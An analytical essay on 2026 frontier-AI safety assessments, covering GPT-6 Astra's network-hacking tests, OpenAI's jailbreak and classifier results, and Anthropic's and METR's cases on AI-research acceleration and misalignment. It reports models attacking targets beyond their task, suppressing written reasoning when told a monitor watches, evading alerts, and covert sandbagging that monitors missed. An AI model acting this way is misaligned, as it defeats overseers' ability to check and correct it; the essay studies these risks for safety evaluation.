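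A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times out of twelve, so its true success rate under these conditions is probably at least 78% (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). In April, the best result on AISI's easier range, "The Last Ones", was three successes in ten.

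Besides using existing hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. Both Astra models have already saturated it, but they still differ in time and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra needing less than half as much of each.

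Conditions in the range were easier than in a well-defended company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. If Sol had the same advantage, its failures show that the error alone did not make the range easy, but they don't show how much longer the Astra models would have taken without it or whether they would have succeeded every time.

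The lack of defenders may matter more. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days, during which a security team could have noticed the attack and cut off access. Defenders would have had less time against GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These results came three months after Astra's release, so they did not affect OpenAI's decision. AISI thinks they support the Critical rating for both models. The results concern attacks on whole networks, whereas OpenAI's experts had tested whether Astra could exploit individual products.

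### Safeguards against misuse

Once OpenAI had established that Astra could carry out serious attacks, it could no longer argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous. It had to show instead that attackers could not make much use of the model and that Astra would not misuse its ability without being asked. OpenAI's scenarios for catastrophic misuse included sabotage of critical infrastructure and a breach of the international financial system that caused billions of dollars in damage.

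OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and used classifiers to block any harmful answers it still gave. It made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seemed risky. OpenAI also gave approved defenders fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Daybreak started in August with two models, a version of Sol that lacked some safeguards and a more permissive model for advanced work.

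The difference between ordinary and approved access gives some idea of how much the safeguards block. When users asked for a working demonstration of an exploit, Astra completed 2.4% of requests with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the basic level of approved access for defenders. In a separate test of advanced cyber work, it fully completed only 3.5% of requests even with Daybreak Blue.

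Attackers are likely to disguise their requests, so OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreaks. Without help from the classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of harmful cyber requests, while Sol refused 59%. This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had generated the prompts by attacking earlier models, which made them unusually likely to work on Sol. Someone attacking Astra would look for prompts that work on it.

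A refusal rate of 91.5% was also too low for OpenAI to rely on refusals alone, because attackers can keep trying. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting a harmful answer, an attacker who sent ten prompts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.915¹⁰). One answer is rarely enough for a serious attack, though, and the classifiers would block some harmful answers.

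OpenAI also tested the model together with its other safeguards. Previously reported jailbreaks produced no working exploits on ExploitBench. Automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private companies, which had more information about the safeguards than ordinary users have, then looked for jailbreaks. They found none that both got around OpenAI's rules and preserved enough of the model's ability to count as serious. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist and aims to make them slow and difficult to find.

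These tests are reasonable evidence that casual misuse will usually fail. They provide less assurance about a well-funded group that keeps trying for months, spreads its work over many accounts or takes over an approved defender's account. OpenAI listed all of these as threats. Its leaders based their decision partly on an internal report about the safeguards, but the company published only a summary to avoid helping attackers.

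OpenAI warned that its safeguards would also sometimes slow or stop harmless tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It expected them to be more disruptive at launch than it wanted them to be in the long run.

### Doubts about alignment and monitoring

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra respected limits much more often than Sol. In one test, after a second model blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In another, when the models met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI created both tests after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them. Astra had also left every target alone in the decoy test.

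AISI got a less reassuring result when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, including open-source software projects. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. All the targets were simulated, so nobody was harmed.

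Clear instructions therefore prevented nearly all of this behaviour. However, people who use AI agents often forget to mention limits that seem obvious to them. Astra often referred to the task's limits in its reasoning before going beyond them. It frequently asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

AISI could not tell how much of this would happen outside a test. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had good reason to think the targets were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before attacking them. A model that makes this mistake could do real damage.

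The finding also shows the limits of the decoy test. OpenAI and AISI both gave Astra a hard cyber task and a chance to attack something else. Astra never attacked the other target in OpenAI's test, but it did in 12% of runs in AISI's. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts OpenAI's description of a careful model that respects boundaries with what independent testers found. The outside tests were also short. Apollo Research, for instance, had three days with the model and could read its reasoning for only two of them.

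OpenAI's second protection against bad conduct is a monitoring system that examines Astra's reasoning and actions. It can pause or stop a task, but it runs alongside the model and may not react before harm occurs. It also does not cover one of the programming interfaces that customers can use to access Astra.

Monitoring had become harder as well. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote down much less of its reasoning, and sometimes none, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. This is encouraging for detecting cyberattacks, because breaking into a system usually leaves clear evidence. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's systems secretly, and it sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent kind of alert,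 which summons the security team.

A model's actions reveal much less when it does badly on purpose, because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of these answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

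This doesn't affect the finding that Astra has Critical cyber ability, but it weakens conclusions that Astra lacks an ability, including OpenAI's finding that Astra was below the High threshold for automating AI research.

AISI estimated that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra has a 50% chance of solving mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes. The figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. This ability is a further reason for concern because the more work a model can do without writing down its reasoning, the less a monitor can learn from what it writes.

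OpenAI considered release justified mainly because Astra had respected limits more often than Sol in OpenAI's tests. The company said it would not let monitoring deteriorate past a certain point without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it did not specify that point.

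## Testing whether AI can automate AI research at Anthropic

OpenAI's experts confirmed Astra's hacking ability by checking that its attack on a browser worked. No test can confirm in the same way whether a model can automate AI research, because the work takes large teams many months and often has no correct answer to check against. Anthropic first relied on timed tasks. When these became too easy for its models, it surveyed its staff and later measured its own rate of progress. In an assessment published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to the company's threshold for automated research.

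### Why faster research is a danger

The main concern in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is that automating AI research could speed up progress so much that every other threat, from biological weapons to sabotage by misaligned models, would "develop very quickly". Developers would then have less time to test each new model and build safeguards for it. Faster research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons could also upset the balance of power between countries. Of all research fields, Anthropic currently tests models only on AI research, because it expects them to be strongest there and finds progress easier to assess than in other fields.

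People might also lose control of the process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible end point, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

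Automation could also weaken the evidence that developers use to judge safety. Once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, a model that is good at deception could manipulate the results. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers at this threshold consider whether AI systems have tampered with much of their key evidence.

### How the threshold changed

In March 2025, Anthropic distinguished two levels of AI research ability. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. But it admitted that the lower level was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

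Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both levels with a single threshold. The company revised the wording twice more by July.

| Policy in force from | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year |
| 2 April 2026 | The same doubling, with a clarification that it applies to AI capabilities as a whole and not to researchers' productivity |
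| 8 July 2026 | Either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or a doubled rate of progress, observed or expected, that is plausibly due in substantial part to automation |

The July wording is stricter in one respect and looser in two. Anthropic now compares its progress with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, which is probably a higher bar than the average pace of 2018 to 2024. But the company only has to expect the doubling, not observe it, and only has to find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause.

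The April clarification matters because doubling progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Fitting two such years of progress into one would take an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years (3³).

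Researchers would need an even larger boost, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. In that model, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at four to nine times. That speed-up would have to keep growing to maintain the faster pace, because the easiest improvements would run out sooner. Cotra's rough guess for late 2026 is tenfold.

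These numbers depend on the model's assumptions. If computing power is a tighter limit than Cotra assumes, even a very large gain in researchers' speed might not double progress. A company's staff could therefore become several times as productive while the company remained below its threshold.

### Timed tasks and the time horizon

Timed tasks were the most direct evidence available while models still failed many of them. The tester records how long a skilled person takes to do a task, then checks whether a model can do it. METR's original set had 170 tasks, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of how people use the results. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, and 97 were software tasks that take between about a minute and 30 hours. Only seven were complex AI research tasks, each taking at least eight hours.

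METR summarizes the results as a time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. It does not measure how long the model itself works. To estimate it, METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

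The measure is useful because it puts very different models on one scale and shows a trend. METR first found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

But the scale only works up to about the length of the longest tasks in the set. Suppose k is 1 and a tester has ten tasks of 30 hours each. A model that completes eight of them has an estimated time horizon of 120 hours, and one that completes nine has a horizon of 270 hours, so one extra success more than doubles the estimate. If the model completes all ten, the estimate has no upper limit, and the tester learns only that the horizon is well above 30 hours.

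METR's 2026 update raised this ceiling by removing flawed tasks and adding longer ones, but models soon approached it again. The Decoder reported that METR could barely measure Claude Mythos. Writing harder tasks is slow because someone has to design each one, make sure a program can score it and pay skilled people to attempt it. Each baseline attempt at a month-long task would take an expert a month.

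The tasks are also tidier than most research. Transformer's critique argues that METR should have based its headline result on another set of tasks, which METR's own researchers accept is closer to engineers' real work. The results on that set would have attracted less attention. Current models do well on organised tasks with automatic scoring, so a time horizon of 30 hours does not mean that a model could do any 30 hours of a researcher's work.

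### How cheating distorts a score

A model can also pass a task without doing the work, for instance by finding the answer in a file or changing the program that checks it. If the tester doesn't notice, the cheat counts as a success and raises the time horizon.

The effect can be large. For example, if a model has a true horizon of eight hours, with k equal to 1, and cheats successfully on a fifth of the tasks it would otherwise fail, it will appear to succeed half the time on tasks where its honest success rate is 37.5% (0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.5). Those tasks take a person about 13.3 hours, so the model's apparent horizon is about two-thirds longer than its true one.

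Testers who catch a model cheating on a task still have to decide how to score the run. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Leaving the run out may overstate its ability if models cheat mostly on tasks they can't solve. Running the task again with the loophole closed is better, but it takes time, and the model may find another loophole.

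Cheating also makes comparisons between models less reliable, because some models cheat far more often than others, as Gray Swan's tests of everyday tasks showed. If scores rise from one model to the next partly because of more cheating, the trend will overstate progress. Cheating also makes a model less useful for automated research, since faked results do not speed up a project.

### Surveys and METR's first review

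As timed tasks became less informative, Anthropic made more use of what its staff reported. Its February 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and supported this partly with a survey of employees who used the model.

In May, METR published a review of that argument, based on the report and some non-public material. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and the framing of its questions was also a problem. METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in such a small survey.

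METR also objected to the argument itself, saying that Anthropic had focused on whether the model could fully automate research and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research well before then. If AI made a company's researchers several times as fast without replacing any of them, asking whether the model could replace a researcher would not reveal the speedup.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By May it had results from its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field of research. Anthropic had not shown in February that its conclusion was right, and METR would probably have disagreed with it on the February evidence alone.

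Larger surveys have similar weaknesses. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR gives reasons to doubt that the true gain is so large. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff, who have access to unreleased models, informally report a gain of about 12 times. That is close to what Cotra estimates is needed to double progress, but it is the same kind of evidence that METR criticised in the spring.

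Counting what people produce doesn't rely on their opinions. Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But more code is not the same as more research, and AI may write longer or less useful code than people do. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that the new code was as concise and useful as the old, and found that several standard economic models all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. In one common model, if coding is half of a researcher's work, eight times as much code means about 2.8 times as much output (8^0.5). Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

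### Tests without an upper bound

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. To get a quick upper bound on the model's ability, METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some based on AI research. If the model had failed most of them, METR could have argued that the model was far from automating research.

Mythos 5 did too well on METR's tasks for METR to set an upper bound on its abilities. It generally beat an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and completed some tasks that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests. METR said that it would need to build more hard tasks to set an upper bound.

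METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects that last several weeks. It based this partly on the kinds of mistakes the model made. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and on a more open-ended research problem it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR also relied on past trends, and limited information from Anthropic suggested that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend.

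A trend is a reasonable substitute for a missing upper bound if progress is steady, but it is least reliable when progress suddenly accelerates, which is the danger in question. The trend was also already several months old, because it came partly from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

By September, METR had largely changed its method. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. In ten business days, it also ran a few of its own tests. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In another, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report.

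These sources can reveal more than a few extra tasks would, because a developer knows how a model has performed over months of internal use. But the evaluator then depends on the company it is evaluating. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

### A factor of two

Anthropic's own tests had the same problem. Its best task-based evaluations were saturated by its August Risk Report, as ai.rud.is notes, and the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. The question was now how fast the company was improving its models, and how much of that was due to AI.

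In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

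METR saw the private version and reviewed the section in November. It calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

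The two judgements are compatible, because a model should reach an early-warning threshold before the danger arrives. But a reader who saw only "not yet" would have concluded that the threshold was still some way off, while the private estimate was too close to two for anyone to know whether the company had crossed it.

### METR's assessment from inside the company

METR reviewed the August report as part of a much larger investigation, published on the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also gave them its analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts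 for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR fitted a trend to the scores of Anthropic's models and compared its slope before and after October 2025.

| What METR compared | Recent progress relative to the earlier rate |
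|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic, from all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices such as which models to include and where to place the break in the trend. At the low end, Anthropic would have accelerated only slightly.

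METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case its own trend might be the better guide to real progress.

This acceleration would have been hard to see in public data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. Including recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card. Specialists had not expected the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the research on password-locked models, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

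The threshold also requires automation to be a plausible cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8. That is less than a doubling, but Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

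Cotra concluded from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The public figures are inconclusive, because the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values well below and well above two. But they make it hard to rule out that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and for the biological weapons threshold, that difficulty had been enough for Anthropic to add safeguards.

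Readers cannot check the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Forecasts for the next year depend heavily on that conclusion. Cotra, for example, argues that a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

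Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the argument. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. But publication would have let other specialists try to interpret it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and that AI companies have been the main source of information about their own technology and its risks.

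### Benchmark scores and real work

METR limited its estimate to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a way to tell whether the model has met it. Much of a researcher's job is deciding which goal to pursue, and a model could improve quickly at well-specified tasks while improving slowly at choosing goals.

Epoch AI measured the difference directly in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own research and operations and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task.

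The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but on this work Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the employee standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. An index of the kind METR used at Anthropic would have shown almost no difference between them. The tasks and graders came from one organisation, so the exact gap might not hold elsewhere. But strict grading affects the comparison less than it affects either score alone, because both models did the same work.

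The models showed faults in research similar to those METR had seen in Mythos 5. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference would matter a great deal in an automated laboratory, where models would review one another's results and decide which experiments to continue.

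Two Claude models were exceptions, doing as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. A model also doesn't have to match an employee to speed one up, since a person can choose the problem, reject weak ideas and leave the model to write the code and run the experiments. Epoch AI's results are therefore good evidence against the first way of meeting Anthropic's threshold, in which models replace its whole research staff, but much weaker evidence against the second, in which people and models together double the rate of progress.

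Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of the measurement problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found from tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### What Anthropic did with the evidence

According to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. But Zinner, writing about the company's statements to investors that month, describes the threshold as met.

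Under the policy, crossing the threshold does not stop development. The planned precautions include ambitious research into security and a central record of all critical AI development work. Anthropic would use AI to search this record for security threats, suspicious conduct by people or models, and irregular training.

Anthropic has since added a 14-day delay as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, the delays would add up to only 12 weeks. Each delay would be about as long as the ten business days METR had with Mythos 5.1, when METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it.

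## Anthropic's August 2026 case that misalignment risk is low

Besides automated research, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report considers whether a model might do serious damage on purpose, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic rated this risk low. It has no reliable way to measure a model's goals, so much of its argument rests on how well its models can hide what they are doing, which is easier to test.

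### Arguments from inability

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer could use to show that a model is safe. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it could not cause one with protections such as monitoring and limited access in place. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause a catastrophe but would not. The last kind relies on the judgement of other AI systems that the developer has reason to trust.

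Inability arguments are attractive because they hold regardless of the model's goals. A model from 2020 that could barely write a short program could not have taken over a company's servers, and nobody had to study its goals to know that. But these arguments stop working once a model gains the ability in question.

The central argument in Anthropic's August 2026 report uses its models' limited ability to hide things as evidence about their goals. If a model that is bad at hiding things had dangerous goals, the company's staff and monitoring programs should have seen signs of them by now. They have seen none that Anthropic considers catastrophic, so it concludes that such goals are unlikely.

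### The eight claims

Anthropic assessed the models it had on 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model for internal use, which it calls Model 2. The company defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Honest mistakes don't count. A misaligned computation may leave no visible trace.

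The report follows eight pathways to disaster, such as deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden flaws planted in code, and a model copying itself out of the company. It divides the risk from these pathways into three parts. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be "pervasive", appearing across a broad range of situations, or "context-dependent", appearing in so few that testing could miss it. For each part,

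risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unprevented

Not every factor has to be small. The chance that the known kind of misalignment exists is high, because Anthropic has observed it in its models, so the argument for that kind depends on the other two factors. For the pervasive kind, Anthropic does not try to show that the harm would be small and is only moderately confident of preventing it, so the argument depends mostly on such misalignment being very unlikely to exist.

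The first of the eight claims is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. Anthropic concedes in the report that many of the other claims fail if this one is false, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out.

| Claim | If the models do have strong covert abilities |
|---|---|
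| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | False |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Weaker, since the known faults may be only those the models did not hide |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Loses most of its support, since a lack of visible signs would mean little |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Loses most of its support, for the same reason |
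| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Fails wherever prevention depends on catching an attempt |
| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | Fails in the same way |
| 7. The eight pathways cover the danger well enough | Largely unaffected |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that a person or a model builds in deliberately is low | Weaker, since a covert model might build it in |

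Claim 3 shows how much the case depends on the first claim. Anthropic supports Claim 3 with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to misbehave and found the results easy to spot, its knowledge of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behavior. It judges that each alone makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

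Combining four lines of evidence in this way works if they can fail separately. If each had an independent 20% chance of missing a severely misaligned model, all four would miss it only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). But suppose there is a 5% chance that such a model has strong covert abilities, and that all four miss it in that case. The chance of missing it is then about 5%, some thirty times as high.

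### Testing whether a model can hide

Anthropic tested its models' ability to conceal their reasoning and actions, and found them poor at it. Such tests assume that the model performs as well as it can, but a model that was good at concealment could also conceal that ability. The reliability of the tests may therefore depend on the model's goals, even though the argument that a model is unable to do something does not.

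A poor score doesn't establish whether a model is unable to hide things or is only pretending to be. Suppose, for illustration, that before the test there is an 80% chance that the model can't hide things, a 15% chance that it can and will show this when asked, and a 5% chance that it can but will pretend otherwise. A poor score eliminates the second possibility. The chance that the model lacks the ability rises to about 94% (80/85), but the chance that it is pretending also rises slightly, to about 6% (5/85). Repeating the test would not reduce that 6%, however often the model failed.

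Anthropic needs evidence, from outside the capability tests themselves, that its models do not sandbag (deliberately underperform). It first gave its reasons for believing that they do not in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, published in October 2025.

### Reasons to think the models are not sandbagging

Anthropic (2025) argued first that it had worked hard to train Opus 4 to perform well and reliably, and that sandbagging under such training would probably be very difficult. Experiments with password-locked models support this, since training often brought out the models' hidden abilities. But METR objected in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic had not described the training in enough detail. If the training mainly rewarded reliability on short tasks, a model could still hold back on long ones, which are the ones that matter for sabotage.

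The point applies more strongly to covert abilities, because a company has strong commercial reasons to train a model to write good code but none to train it to deceive its overseers. The ordinary pressure to improve performance therefore affects the ability that Claim 1 is about only indirectly. Testers could deliberately train a model for that ability. Anthropic tried a small amount of fine-tuning on one of its tests of Opus 4's deception, without success. That is some evidence that the model had little hidden ability to find, although the company also said it lacked high confidence in its elicitation and thought better prompts might noticeably raise the scores.

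Another of Anthropic's reasons was that Opus 4 had little to gain from appearing unreliable. Anthropic gives an unreliable model fewer tasks and less access, so a model planning sabotage would give up opportunities by appearing unreliable. METR disagreed, arguing that a patient model might prefer to have its developer underestimate it, or misjudge how fast models are improving, while it waited for a better opportunity or a more capable successor. Anthropic's argument about what Opus 4 had to gain is the weakest of its reasons, because it requires guessing the plans of a model whose goals are in question. It also applies poorly to covert abilities, because a model that seemed bad at hiding things would lose little useful work and its developer might watch it less closely.

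The steady trend across models is better evidence. Opus 4 continued a long record in which each model was somewhat more reliable than the last but still made obvious mistakes. This record would be misleading only if models had quickly gone from being truly unreliable to being reliable and both able and inclined to fake unreliability. Anthropic said that without a record of similar models trained in similar ways, it would have been more worried and would have wanted to rely more on evidence from the model's internal activity.

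Sandbagging of this kind requires several abilities at once, and a model seems unlikely to acquire them all without the sandbagging being noticed in an intermediate version. But this argument depends on smooth progress. Claude Mythos Preview was a much larger step than usual in April 2026, and METR later estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had about doubled. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

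Anthropic also relied on Opus 4's written reasoning. To fake its poor results on the deception tests, the model would have had to recognise the tests and decide to underperform without writing any of this down, while showing almost no sign of the same motive elsewhere. Anthropic thought this very unlikely because Opus 4 seemed to need written reasoning for anything complicated.

METR's main disagreement with the pilot report was over whether Opus 4 could deliberately do badly on a test without revealing this in its reasoning. METR accepted that the model could not carry out a complex plan without leaving evidence, but doing badly on a test may not require a complex plan. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that would never appear in its text. Anthropic had also acknowledged that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from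 revealing harmful information in its reasoning. METR still considered such hidden reasoning unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and the experience with earlier models, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

All of these reasons are about probability. Together they made a fairly strong case about Opus 4, which struggled with tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, but they are harder to apply to the models of 2026.

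### METR's October 2026 review

METR reviewed the August argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from the July models was low, but it based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

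The last point is the most damaging because it means Anthropic could use the same methods on a more dangerous model and reach the same rating. The rating is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, even if it is correct.

METR also became more worried about Anthropic's monitoring after reading the unredacted report, because examples left out of the public version suggested that the monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. From an earlier test inside Anthropic, METR (2026) had concluded that a person could defeat the company's monitors with modest effort but that current models would find this very hard, so here too the protection came largely from what the models could not yet do.

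Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic gave METR staff for later work. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. More access might have settled some of METR's doubts or added to them.

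### Zvi's objections

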